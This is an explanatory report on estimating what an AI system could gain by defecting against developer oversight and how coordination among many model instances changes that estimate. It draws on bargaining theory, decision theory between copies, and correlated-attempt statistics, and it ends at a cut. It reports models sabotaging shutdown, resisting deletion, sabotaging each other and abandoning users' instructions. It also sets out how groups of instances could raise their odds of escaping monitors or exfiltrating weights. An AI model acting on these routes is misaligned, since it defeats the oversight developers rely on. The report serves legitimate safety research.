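# How coordination among many AI instances changes estimates of what an AI system could gain by defecting

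## What a defection payoff estimate is and what it is used for

A defection payoff estimate is a judgment of how much an AI system could expect to gain, measured by its own goals, if it acted against its developer's oversight instead of accepting it. Oversight here means the developer's power to monitor, test, retrain and shut down the system. Defection means any act against that oversight, from quietly spoiling a piece of safety research to copying the model out of the developer's data center. A developer trains a model once and then runs many copies of it, called instances, each with its own context and task.

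Developers need the estimate because training does not reliably produce the goals they intend. A system with goals of its own has reason to accept oversight only if accepting is worth more to it than defecting. Developers can tighten monitoring and security until defection seldom succeeds, or they can offer the system more for cooperating. In both cases, they need an estimate of the defection payoff to know when they have done enough.

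### The formula

Write *p* for the chance that defection succeeds, *S* for the value of success to the AI system, *F* for the value of failure and *C* for the value of cooperating. Then:

defection payoff = *p* × *S* + (1 − *p*) × *F*

and the system does better to cooperate when *C* is larger than this sum. The weighting by probability is the standard one for choices under risk. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, derived it from a few assumptions about consistent preference, and noted that the resulting numbers have no fixed zero or unit. One can therefore set failure at 0 and success at 100 without changing any choice.

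Suppose that successful defection is worth 100 to a model (*S*), failed defection is worth 0 (*F*), and the developer's offer for cooperating is worth 5 (*C*). If one instance acting alone succeeds 2 percent of the time, defecting has an expected value of 0.02 × 100 = 2, which is less than the offer. The break-even chance of success is (*C* − *F*) / (*S* − *F*), which here is 5 percent.

Developers get a percentage like this from single-instance tests. One instance works in a simulated company network or codebase and has a harmful goal alongside its ordinary task. The testers count the runs in which it reaches that goal without the monitor catching it. If it succeeds in two runs out of a hundred, the estimate is 2 percent. This estimate has flaws that matter once instances can work together.

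The other three quantities are harder to measure because they depend on what the model wants. In *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes an AI as choosing to go rogue when its best rogue option beats its best non-rogue option. He separates three motives behind that choice: how much the AI wants the power that success would bring, how much it dislikes the means of getting there, and how much it dislikes what follows failure. The formula has no separate term for dislike of the means, so that dislike has to be subtracted from both *S* and *F*. A model that is averse to lying, for example, would count the lies against defecting whether or not the attempt succeeded.

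The value of defecting also depends on the AI's attitude to risk, which simple payoff numbers don't show. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* gives the example of a model with an even chance of taking over. If the model's utility is proportional to its resources, the attempt is worth as much to it as a guaranteed half of the universe, and it would cooperate only if offered more than that. Forethought proposes training models to value each further unit of resources less than the last. If utility grew with the square root of resources, for example, an even chance of everything would be worth only as much as a guaranteed quarter, and an offer worth 5 on a scale of 100 would require a quarter of one percent of the resources at stake instead of 5 percent.

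### Outside option and threat point

A system will accept an offer only if it is worth more than the defection payoff. Predicting the terms two bargainers will settle on requires separating the *outside option* from the *threat point*, a distinction economists often missed. The outside option is the best a party can get by leaving the bargain and acting without the other side. The threat point is the pair of payoffs, one for each side, that follows if they never agree. For a model under oversight, leaving means defecting, while failing to agree means continuing to work, monitored and unpaid, until the developer replaces it.

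Nash's 1950 bargaining solution starts from the threat point, which is what each side gets if they do not cooperate. Nash set this to zero for both sides and showed that, under assumptions that include equal bargaining skill, rational bargainers choose the agreement that maximizes the product of their gains. If the threat point is (*d*₁, *d*₂) instead, they maximize (*u*₁ − *d*₁)(*u*₂ − *d*₂), so a party that does better in disagreement also does better in the deal. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended the theory to cases where threats play a role. Each side first commits to what it will do if talks fail, and these commitments determine the threat point.

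The value of walking away should not automatically be used as *d*. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) studies bargainers who take turns making offers and want to settle either because delay is costly or because talks might break down. As these pressures become negligible, the outcome approaches Nash's solution, provided that the modeler has chosen the proper disagreement point. The survey *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) explains that the option to leave affects the deal only if it is worth more to a party than what that party would get from the bargain anyway. In that case, the party receives exactly the value of its outside option and the other side keeps the rest.

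Suppose for now that agreement in the example creates 10 units of value for the developer and the model to divide, and that deadlock gives both of them nothing. An even split gives the model 5, which is one way to arrive at the example's offer. The model's outside option is worth 2. Anyone who mistook that for its threat payoff would maximize (*x* − 2)(10 − *x*) and conclude that the model should get 6. But the developer has no reason to offer more than 5, because it knows the model won't leave for 2 when it can stay for 5. The deal therefore stays at 5 as the chance of successful defection rises from 2 percent to 5 percent. Between 5 and 10 percent, the developer must give up one more unit for each additional percentage point, and above 10 percent no division of the surplus will keep the model from defecting. An error in the estimate can therefore be harmless below 5 percent, but above that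 it can lead the developer to offer too much or too little.

The outside option principle has some laboratory support. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, had people bargain with outside options available and found that the principle's prediction performed well against the conventional one. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein point out, however, that the result depends on when a party can leave. It holds when a party can leave only after hearing and refusing an offer. If the party can leave right after the other side refuses its own offer, as someone on the telephone can hang up, its threat to leave affects the outcome in some equilibria but not in others. The ability to make binding commitments would matter too. In June 2026 DiGiovanni, in *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, modeled advanced AIs that might be able to make credible commitments that humans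 cannot, with each AI stating its demands and what it would do if talks failed. A model that could bind itself in this way to defect unless it got 7 might extract more than the outside option principle allows, though one that could only announce the intention probably could not.

The closest analogue to the defection payoff in this literature comes from the study of war and litigation. In *Bargaining in the Shadow of Power*, Powell (1996) gave each bargainer the option of trying to impose a settlement. A bargainer who tries this wins the whole prize with some probability and loses something whether or not the attempt succeeds. If both sides prefer what ordinary bargaining would give them, the option has no effect. If one side would rather fight, the other in effect makes a single best offer, and the dissatisfied side accepts it or fights. Conflict can still occur because neither side knows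 how much the other would lose by fighting, so an offer that would satisfy most opponents may be too low for a determined one. A developer is in much the same position when it estimates *S* and *F* for a model whose goals it cannot read.

### Salib and Goldstein's game

Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, put the comparison at the center of an argument about law. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, model humans and AIs as two players, with a single player on the AI side however many copies may be running. Each can attack the other or ignore it. A human attack includes shutdown, retraining or total control. An AI attack is any strategy that might stop humans from pursuing their goals, which makes it the extreme end of what counts as defection. The payoffs are as follows, with the AI's first:

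| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI ignores** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

The AI gets more by attacking whatever the humans do. It gets 1,000 instead of 0 if they attack, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if they don't. The same is true for the humans, so both attack and get 1,000 each, although mutual restraint would have given them 3,000 each. Salib and Goldstein think current law produces this situation, since an AI system is its owner's property and the owner has every incentive to switch off a model whose goals differ from the owner's. They add that the threat of punishment would do little to deter such a model because it already expects to be shut down. The formula gives the same result. If cooperating is worth no more to the AI than a failed defection, *C* equals *F* and the break-even chance of success is zero, so even a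 very small chance of success makes defection worthwhile.

One proposed remedy is a right not to be deleted or needlessly reprogrammed. When humans exploit the AI and it obeys, this right shifts 1,500 from the humans to the AI, leaving the AI with 1,500 and the humans with 3,500. The AI then does better by obeying than by attacking, and the humans still do better by exploiting the AI than by ignoring it. The transfer has to exceed 1,000 to keep the AI from attacking, and it has to leave the humans more than 3,000. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no transfer could do both. Whether a given concession gets the parties out of the prisoner's dilemma therefore depends heavily on the exact payoffs, even though the claim that they are in one does not.

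Their preferred remedy is to give AIs the right to make contracts, hold property and sue. Ordinary trades, such as computing power for a new vaccine, are small enough for courts to enforce and can continue indefinitely. In the model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, so 1,667 trades bring the AI just over 5,000, the most it could gain by attacking a peaceful partner. Trade has to beat that maximum, not just the 1,000 the AI gets when both sides fight. If the attack were worth ten times as much, the AI would have to expect ten times as many trades. It also has to expect to remain in operation long enough to make them, which is a strong assumption about a model that its developer may retire within a year.

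Salib and Goldstein limit the argument to systems of moderate power. Humans can reliably control a low-power system no matter how much its interests conflict with theirs, so *p* in the formula is close to 0. A high-power system could reliably overpower humanity, so its *p* is close to 1. A bargain can make the most difference for systems between these extremes.

### Deals with early misaligned models

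*Making deals with early schemers*, a Redwood Research proposal by Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris, starts from the lower part of that range. It concerns models that secretly pursue their own goals but have no more than about a 1 percent chance of gaining significant control over the future. In its scenario, such a model automates software engineering at an AI company in 2028. The model finds security holes but none that are useful to it, so it mostly does its work and occasionally sabotages safety research. Its more capable successor eventually takes over. The paper argues that a deal with the first model could have prevented this.

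The developer would pay into a foundation charged with furthering the model's interests, and most of the money would stay in escrow until better tools could establish whether the model had kept its side of the deal. In return, the model would stop its sabotage, reveal the security holes it knew of and demonstrate its own misalignment. The deal looks attractive to the model because a takeover of its own would probably fail and it can expect to be obsolete soon. It might still gain if a successor took over, but only if the successor wanted what the early model wanted, whether by coincidence, out of gratitude or because the early model had covertly shaped its training. All of these routes seem doubtful. Any value from them counts toward the defection payoff only to the extent that the model's own sabotage makes that value more likely.

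The most the developer should offer depends on how much the model's help would reduce later risk and on the developer's alternatives, including a deal with another AI. The main bottleneck, according to the paper, is credibility. If the model thinks a promise worth 10 has an even chance of being kept, the promise is worth 5 to it, as in the example. At any confidence below 20 percent, the promise is worth less than the 2 that defection offers. Negotiating is also risky for the model, since the developer may learn something damaging about it and use it, while the model by default forgets the conversation. In Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, Salib similarly argues that a model that admits to misalignment risks being modified or kept out of use by its developer. *C* has to be calculated after deducting for both the doubt about the promise and the risks of negotiating.

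### Whether a model has aims to bargain over

All of these calculations assume an AI system with preferences stable enough to quantify, and current models may not have them. Stastny and his coauthors acknowledge that a model might be fragmented, scheming in some contexts and chasing reward in others, or that it might accept a deal for no particular reason and then not honor it. They suggest paying only if the model turns out to have been scheming and able to help.

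Alexa Pan, who studies such deals at Redwood Research, told Transformer that a model need only act as though it can make deals. On this view, the offer has to change what the model does, whether or not the model wants anything in a deeper sense. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood and Kyle Fish of Anthropic tried to test this with Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model. They let it object to tasks it disliked, offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes of its choice, and looked at whether this kept it from lying to them. The model took the deal more than 75 percent of the time, and the experimenters paid. But the money made no more difference than a chance to take its objection to Fish, who works on model welfare. The model responded to being offered something, but the result gives little basis for assigning a value to the payment itself, and a figure like the 5 in the example remains an assumption for any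 real model.

It is also unclear whom the developer would be dealing with. According to Transformer, an agreement with one chat instance may not bind the others.

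## Whether copies of a model count as one party

A developer that wants to offer terms has to know how many parties it is dealing with. It has one defection payoff to estimate and one agreement to reach if fifty instances act as one, but fifty of each if every instance decides for itself.

### Three ways to count

The simplest answer is that copies of a model count as one party because they all run on the same weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds to an input. The weights hold whatever goals the model picked up in training, so every instance starts with the same ones. Instances also behave alike. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 30 agents running on the same model that came online together to build a game. Eighteen of them gave their branch of the code the same name.

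One reason to count each instance separately is that its behavior depends on its context as well as its weights. One instance may be repairing a billing system while another checks the repair for errors, and neither has access to the other's context. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes an AI agent's goals as the product of its training, the provider's standing instructions, the user's request, stored memories and the environment. All instances of a model share the same training, but the other factors can differ between them.

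Arbel and colleagues would count agents by their goals instead, so instances would be one party only if they share the same goals. They illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty, in a town where Anna gets the blame whenever either of them misbehaves. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna doesn't deter Betty. But if both twins are content as long as one of them gets what she wants, Anna will gladly take the punishment, and the town has to punish both. For a developer, the punishment corresponds to *F*, the value of failure. Shutting down an instance that tried to defect lowers *F* only if the instance loses something it cares about.

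This answer seems the most useful for estimating a defection payoff, since the payoff depends on the AI system's goals. It is also the hardest to apply, because nobody can observe those goals directly. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that two instances can behave alike while pursuing different goals, or differently while pursuing the same one.

### Aims about the world and aims about oneself

Two instances can have goals described in the same words and still be rivals. Suppose both are trying to make a program run faster. If they only want the program to be faster, it makes no difference which of them does the work, but if each wants to be the one rewarded for it, one's success is the other's loss. Philosophers call the second kind of aim *indexical*, because its content depends on who holds it. Arbel and colleagues point out that training a model to be helpful might produce either a wish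 that the user get help or a wish to be the one who helps.

The difference affects every term in the formula. Suppose fifty instances in the running example could defect together, and leave aside for now how their number affects the chance of success. If they are one party, that party weighs the whole prize of 100. If they are separate but all want the same change in the world, each still weighs the whole 100, because the change gives each of them everything it wanted. But if each instance wants resources for itself, they have to share the prize, and each weighs a share of only 2.

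Smaller shares do not by themselves make the group easier to satisfy. If the instances also have to share the developer's offer of 5, each gets 0.1, and the break-even chance of success is still 0.1 / 2, or 5 percent. The cases differ in how much an instance loses if the attempt fails. If the developer responds to a failed attempt by deleting the instances involved, and each instance counts its own deletion as a loss of 1, the break-even chance rises to (0.1 + 1) / (2 + 1), or about 37 percent. But an instance whose aim concerns the world loses little by being deleted if other copies survive to pursue the same aim, so it might accept a large risk of deletion for a small improvement in the group's chances.

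The same distinction determines whether a promise has any value to a model. Arbel and colleagues discuss Anthropic's commitment to preserve its models' weights, which the company made partly to reduce resistance to shutdown. This should reassure a model that regards any copy of its weights as itself, but it offers nothing to an instance that identifies with one conversation.

Which of these a model resembles may depend on what its developer teaches it about itself. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, trained five open-weight models on 1,200 short dialogues about what "I" refers to. One version of each model learned that it was its weights, another that it was its goal, and others that they were their preferences, their model family or the single running process. The dialogues contained no wishes or value judgments. Hao and Ho then described an identical deployment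 running elsewhere and asked whether it was the model itself. They also asked whether the model would approve its own shutdown if a substitute took over its work. The percentages are averages over the five models:

| What the model learned that it is | Calls an identical copy itself | Accepts replacement by an identical copy | Accepts replacement by an unrelated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (before training) | under 1 | 47 | 58 |
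| Its weights | 70 | 74 | 18 |
| Its goal | 80 | 95 | 52 |
| Its preferences | 83 | 84 | 13 |
| This running process | 0 | 11 | 5 |

Before this training, the models did not regard a copy as themselves and were, if anything, slightly more willing to give way to a stranger than to a copy. Afterward, most versions treated a single instance as expendable as long as the thing they identified with survived. The version that identified with its weights also became 45 percentage points more likely to reject a plan to delete every copy of them. In the versions whose self could exist in several places, approval for making an unneeded extra copy rose from 15 percent to between 42 and 53 percent. The models made these choices in hypothetical scenarios, with no tools and nothing real at stake, so the figures show only how easily a developer can change the answers a model gives about its copies.

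Some weaker evidence comes from behavior. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. When the researchers told the models that the machine held the only copy of the model, and that it would never run again, the models that already resisted shutdown resisted more. Arbel and colleagues take this to suggest that some models care about their copies. But the effect was fairly small, and the added sentence may have increased resistance only by making the shutdown sound final.

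### The prisoner's dilemma against a copy

Instances with selfish aims might still act together if each expects the others to choose as it does. The standard way to study this is a prisoner's dilemma in which both players are copies of the same agent. The LessWrong post *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* uses these payoffs, with this instance's first:

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
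|---|---|---|
| **This instance cooperates** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **This instance defects** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

Each player is in effect deciding whether to give up 1 so that the other gets 2. "Cooperate" and "defect" here describe how the instances treat each other. If cooperating means taking a risk so that the other instance can escape monitoring, two instances that cooperate with each other are jointly defecting against the developer.

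Causal decision theory evaluates an act by what it causes. The instance cannot influence its copy's separate choice. As in Salib and Goldstein's game, defecting has a higher payoff whatever the other player does. The theory therefore recommends defecting, and two copies that follow it get nothing.

Evidential decision theory evaluates an act by its expected outcome, given that the agent chooses it. Let *q* be the chance that the copy makes the same choice. The expected value of cooperating is *q* − (1 − *q*), or 2*q* − 1, and that of defecting is 2(1 − *q*). Cooperating is better when *q* is above three quarters. An exact copy with the same input should easily pass that threshold, but an instance with a different task and a long history of its own might not.

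The philosopher David Lewis argued in 1979 that the prisoner's dilemma is a version of Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has already decided whether to put money in a box based on what it expects the chooser to do. Lewis favored the causal answer, which is to defect because one player's choice doesn't affect the other's. Douglas Hofstadter argued instead that players will cooperate if they assume the others will reach the same conclusion they do, and he called such players *superrational*. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) note in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* that this reasoning has often seemed a philosophical curiosity with little relevance to humans. It fits AI agents better, because two of them may use the same module to decide.

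Causal decision theory implies that selfish copies will defect jointly only if something gives each of them a reason to do its part, such as a contract or the prospect of dealing with each other again. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* includes a theorem that, with a suitable mechanism, selfish players can sustain any outcome they all strictly prefer to an equilibrium of the original game. Evidential decision theory implies that sufficiently similar copies can defect jointly without such a mechanism and without communicating.

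Both arguments assume selfish aims. If the instances care only about a shared result in the world, each should count the total, which is 2 when both cooperate, 1 when one does and 0 when neither does. Cooperating adds 1 whatever the copy chooses, so both theories recommend it and the dilemma disappears. A timing problem can remain if an attempt succeeds only when several instances act at once and a lone attempt is wasted. A causal reasoner will then act only if it expects the others to.

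Larger groups make the evidential argument less secure. Kundu and colleagues define a similarity *b*, the chance that when one player changes course, another does too. Their theory gives the usual Nash equilibrium, in which nobody gains by changing strategy alone, when *b* is 0, and requires all players to choose whatever is best if everyone chooses it when *b* is 1. For values in between, an equilibrium in their theory falls short of that best result by at most a fraction 1 − *b*^(*n*−1) of the range of payoffs, where *n* is the number of players. With *b* at 0.95, the possible shortfall is 5 percent for two players but 92 percent for fifty. Full cooperation can still survive in particular games, such as the one where players contribute to a common pot, in which it is the only equilibrium once *b* exceeds one half.

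### How models treat their copies in games

Current models mostly defect when they have no information about the other player, as causal decision theory recommends. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that recent models consistently defect in social dilemmas played only once. Kundu and colleagues told nine models how similar the other player was, on a scale from 0 to 100 percent. Six always defected at 0 percent and always cooperated at 100 percent, with the change complete somewhere between 60 and 80 percent. GPT 5.4 mini defected even at 100 percent, reasoning that it had no control over the other player. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70 percent of its runs at 80 percent similarity, but its cooperation fell back to zero as similarity rose further.

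The models that cooperated gave mostly selfish reasons, and explicitly superrational ones became more common as the similarity score rose. However, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to the scores even when the prompt said they came from comparing random die rolls or coin tosses. An instance could therefore overestimate how closely its copies' choices will match its own, and join an attempt that no other copy joins.

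Models seem to base cooperation on how closely they expect another party's choices to match their own, not on whether it is a copy. Za, Panos and Čuhel, in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, analyzed more than 200,000 decisions by seven models and found that models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices matched their own as with a copy whose choices matched. This suggests that a coordinating group need not consist of copies, and that copies may lose any advantage they had in coordinating if their contexts drift apart.

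An earlier experiment also found no general tendency for models to favor their copies. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, had pairs of models play 20 rounds of a game in which each could put up to 10 points into a common pot. They told some models that they were playing against themselves, which was untrue in the first two of the three studies. In the first study, being told this made models contribute less when both players had instructions to pursue the common good. GPT-4o contributed about 2.3 points less per round. Being told this made GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 contribute more when they had instructions to maximize their own payoff. Most of these effects shrank when the researchers reworded the prompts and stopped repeating the rules each round.

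Recognizing a copy also helps with only some kinds of joint action. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told thirteen models only that the other player was running the same model. They scored the results on a scale where 0 was the worst symmetric equilibrium and 1 was the best joint outcome. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1 in five of the seven types of game. Most of the smaller open-weight models scored between 0.2 and 0.65 in the prisoner's dilemma. But several of those smaller models scored below −0.5, close to the worst possible result, in games that reward players for choosing differently, because two copies with the same information tend to pick the same role. A plan that needs one instance to act and another to keep watch could therefore fail unless something distinguishes the instances.

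Training can change these tendencies. In the post on Kimi, the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 played many rounds of the copy's dilemma. Each attempt was graded by the points it would earn on average against other attempts by the same model, and those that scored above average were reinforced. A cooperator never scores above its group's average, so training favored defecting, even though a group of cooperators earns more than a group of defectors. Afterward, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to say that causal decision theory is correct. Before training it never called cooperating with a copy irrational in 20 attempts, and after training it did so 18 times. The setup was much simpler than real training, and production models currently lean toward cooperation. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each endorsed functional decision theory in 100 out of 100 samples. Under that theory, an agent should make the choice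 that would be best for every copy of its decision procedure to make, so it should cooperate with an exact copy.

### Copies with incompatible tasks

In August 2026, Anthropic ran a more practical test of the claim that shared weights make copies one party. Three instances of the same Claude model, each on its own virtual machine, had to rewrite the same Python program, which ran on a fourth machine. Each was told to use a different programming language, and none knew at the start that the others existed. The researchers ran 120 such episodes for each model and watched each episode for four hours.

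Every model Anthropic tested soon assumed that the others were obstructing it on purpose, and turned to sabotage. Instances locked one another's accounts, ran programs that repeatedly shut down the others' work, and disguised malicious code as a rival's. Anthropic sorted the endings into four kinds: force, when one instance locked the others out; passivity, when all but one gave up; truce, when all agreed to a resolution; and no settlement. Claude Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98 percent of its episodes. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models usually settled within two hours, though in some Mythos runs one instance locked the others out, then reversed this and made peace.

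These instances did not behave as one party. But their conflicting aims came from their instructions, not from training. They would all have shared any long-term goal that training gave them, and the experiment does not show whether they would have united around it. The truces show how separate parties can become a coalition. Instances worked out that the others had conflicting orders and no hostile intent, apologized, cleaned up their code and asked a human to step in. In several Mythos 5 episodes, they instead held a contest over which version of the program performed best. In one, the instance programming in Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favor Rust. It won, and the losers dropped their own users' instructions to honor a deal the instances had made among themselves.

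Behaving alike does not guarantee a good result for the group either. In another Anthropic experiment, agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which they could talk to one another. They all settled on the same strategy and then all defected at once, which badly reduced their total reward. Anthropic mentions this only briefly, as an example of conformity, and gives no figures. Still, it shows a difference between making the same choice and using that similarity to benefit the group, which is missing from the argument for a single party. The agents' choices matched almost perfectly, as the evidential case for cooperating requires, but they did not use the match to cooperate.

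### Misalignment that depends on context

A group of instances might also come to share an aim that the model does not have in general. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, distinguishes the classic threat, in which a model pursues the same hidden goal in every situation, from *context-dependent* misalignment, in which the bad aim arises only in certain circumstances. For example, a model that normally follows instructions might start to pursue a high score by any means once it is stuck on a hard test.

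Such an aim can still arise in many instances at once, because copies tend to react to the same circumstances in the same way. Anderson describes two routes. The aim can spread from agent to agent, as one instance's messages or example lead others to adopt it. In the OpenAI incident of July 2026, agents cited their peers' actions as a reason to continue an attack. The aim can also spread from the environment, when many instances work in the same codebase or visit the same website and something there triggers it in all of them. Anderson notes that Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) studied the first route and found the risk easy to mitigate at present. Filters might not catch the second as easily, since no instance has to send anything to another.

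Testing a single instance cannot show whether misaligned behavior comes from a shared trigger or from isolated lapses. Suppose an instance shows misaligned behavior in 1 percent of test runs. If fifty instances each go wrong independently, the chance that all fifty do so together is practically zero. If they go wrong only when they meet a feature of their common environment, and that happens 1 percent of the time, that chance is 1 percent. The average number of misaligned instances is the same in both cases, but the developer faces a group of them only in the second.

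Anderson considers correlated failures of this kind less dangerous than a conspiracy of scheming instances, but thinks that AI companies underestimate them. An argument that a model is safe because it has no consistent goals across contexts would not rule out these failures. They also make bargaining harder, because an instance that the developer approaches in ordinary circumstances may not yet have the aim that the offer is meant to outweigh.

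## What a group of instances can achieve that one cannot

In the running example, one instance acting alone succeeds 2 percent of the time, and the developer's offer of 5 is enough to keep it cooperating. If other instances take part, the developer has to compare its offer with what the whole group could get, which can't be calculated by multiplying the single-instance figure by the number of instances.

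### Coalition value

Cooperative game theory studies what groups of players can gain by acting together. It assigns a number to every possible group, and this assignment is called the *characteristic function*. *Cooperative Games* (Serrano, 2007) describes the number as the total payoff that the group's members can share. Textbooks write it as *v*(*S*), but *S* already stands for the value of success in the formula for the defection payoff, so this report uses *G* for the group and *v*(*G*) for its coalition value.

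The definition assumes that the group has formed and that nobody outside it can stop it from obtaining *v*(*G*). When the players are instances of a model, the outsiders include the developer and its monitors, so *v*(*G*) is what the group could get despite them. If failure is worth 0 and success is worth 100, *v*(*G*) is 100 times the group's chance of success. A test of a single instance estimates *v* for a group of one.

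That can be a poor guide to larger groups. Serrano gives the example of three voters who decide by majority. One voter alone can secure nothing, so *v* is 0, but any two can secure everything, so *v* is 1. Someone who tested the voters one at a time would conclude that none of them had any power. Instances at a company that requires two approvals for every code change are in a similar position. The example also shows that a selfish group can be unstable, because whatever split the voters agree on, some pair could do better by breaking away. Instances that all want the same change in the world avoid this problem because they have nothing to split.

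Theorists often assume that *v* is *superadditive*, meaning that two groups with no members in common get at least as much together as the sum of what they get apart:

*v*(*G* ∪ *H*) ≥ *v*(*G*) + *v*(*H*)

According to Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *Coalitional Game Theory*, it is justified to assume superadditivity, meaning that groups can achieve at least as much together as separately, when they can always work without interfering with one another. Copies of a model do sometimes interfere. In one Anthropic experiment, agents managed job queues on a system with limited bandwidth and had no other way to coordinate. They flooded it with up to 30 automated requests a second, and in one run 2.4 million requests led to only 117 accepted jobs. Agents that could agree to take turns would have done far better, but a group needs a way to agree before it can count on the superadditive value.

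When there is only one prize, adding up the instances' separate chances of success overstates the group's chance. If two instances each succeed 2 percent of the time, independently of each other, the chance that at least one succeeds is 3.96 percent rather than 4, because occasionally both would have succeeded. The difference is trivial for two instances, but for fifty, simple addition would make success certain, which is far too high. Superadditivity still holds if *v* counts only what an instance can secure against a rival. If the rival tries first and takes the prize whenever it succeeds, the other instance wins in 0.98 × 0.02, or 1.96 percent, of cases. Two such values add up to 3.92 percent, which is less than the pair's 3.96 percent.

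### More attempts

Making more attempts requires the least organization. Suppose fifty instances each try once, each with an independent 2 percent chance of success, and one success is enough. The probability that all fifty fail is 0.98^50, or about 36 percent, so the group succeeds about 64 percent of the time. Three attempts raise the chance of success above 5 percent, where the developer's offer stops being sufficient. Six raise it above 10 percent, where no division of the surplus in the example would keep the model from defecting. These figures make the generous assumption that the developer does not stop the remaining attempts after the first one fails.

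The 64 percent chance that at least one of fifty attempts succeeds also assumes that the attempts are independent, but copies tend to fail alike. If the monitor detects one instance's approach, it will probably detect the same approach when another instance tries it. If each attempt still has a 2 percent chance of success, but there is a 0.8 probability that all fifty succeed or fail together and they are otherwise independent, the group's chance falls to 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.64, or about 14 percent.

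Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, treat this as a problem in survey statistics. Fifty attempts by one model are like survey answers from fifty people in the same household, which carry less information than answers from fifty strangers. They prove that the chance that at least one of *n* such attempts succeeds is at most 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, the formula behind the 64 percent, and that it reaches this bound only when the attempts are uncorrelated. They also calculate an *effective number* of attempts, *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*), where *ρ* is the correlation between the outcomes of any two. With *ρ* at 0.8, fifty attempts count as about 1.2.

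The chance of at least one success in the example is 14 percent. Putting the effective number of attempts, 1.2, into the formula in place of fifty would give 2.5 percent, which is wrong because the effective number measures how precisely a set of runs estimates the average success rate. The chance of at least one success depends on the whole distribution of success rates, and two distributions with the same average and the same correlation can give very different results. The table compares three cases, all with an average success rate of 2 percent. The correlation between attempts is 0.8 in the second and third. In the third, each situation has its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution, which Bay and Yearick use to represent differences in difficulty. The model almost always fails in most of these situations and almost always succeeds in a few.

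| Attempts | Independent | All share one fate with probability 0.8 | Success rate varies by situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 5 | 10% | 3.5% | 2.9% |
| 50 | 64% | 14% | 4.0% |
| 500 | over 99.9% | 22% | 5.1% |

With fifty attempts, the offer of 5 is still enough in the last column but far too low in the other two. A developer that knew both the success rate and the correlation exactly could still misjudge whether the offer is enough.

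Existing measurements suggest that differences between situations matter most. Bay and Yearick found that repeated attempts at the same problem are close to independent, and that attempts look alike mainly because some problems are much harder for the model than others. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports the same pattern for small models that estimated quantities. On three of four sets of questions, the errors in two answers by the same model had a correlation of about 0.9. This correlation nearly disappeared after the researchers subtracted the average error on each question, which means that the model had a consistent bias on each question and its remaining errors were close to random.

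Neither study involved defection, but the finding has a natural counterpart there, where each problem is a particular monitor guarding a particular system. A single-instance success rate of 2 percent could mean that the model has a 2 percent chance against every such system, in which case at least one of fifty attempts on the same system would probably succeed. Or it could mean that one system in fifty has a weakness the model can always exploit and the rest have none. In that case a second attempt on the same system adds nothing, and the group gains only by spreading its attempts over different systems.

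A group could also recruit other models so that its members are less likely to succeed or fail together. On the same three sets of questions, the errors of different models had a correlation of about 0.6. The study found no clear sign that models from the same family made more similar errors than other models did. However, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more similar among models that share a developer or a base architecture, and among more accurate models. If the trend with accuracy continues, recruiting other models will add less variety as they improve.

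Repeated attempts help only if one success is enough. If one of fifty instances copies a model's weights out of the data center, it has succeeded regardless of what the others did. But if the group can make only one attempt and each instance suggests a plan, the group has to recognize the good plan among the fifty. Bay and Yearick show that a vote among repeated answers settles on the model's most common answer. If that answer is wrong, adding votes makes the group more likely to choose it.

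A group could also spend its computing power on one long attempt instead of many short ones. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK AI Security Institute, reports tests that varied how many tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, an agent could use on a task. About 8 percent of the institute's narrow cybersecurity tasks were solved only with budgets of at least 10 million tokens. No model could complete a simulated network attack called The Last Ones, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, with less than 30 million. If fifty instances divided 30 million tokens equally, each would have 600,000, and their separate attempts would probably all fail where one long attempt might succeed. A single-instance test with a tight budget can therefore underestimate even what one instance can do.

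### Pooled findings and specialization

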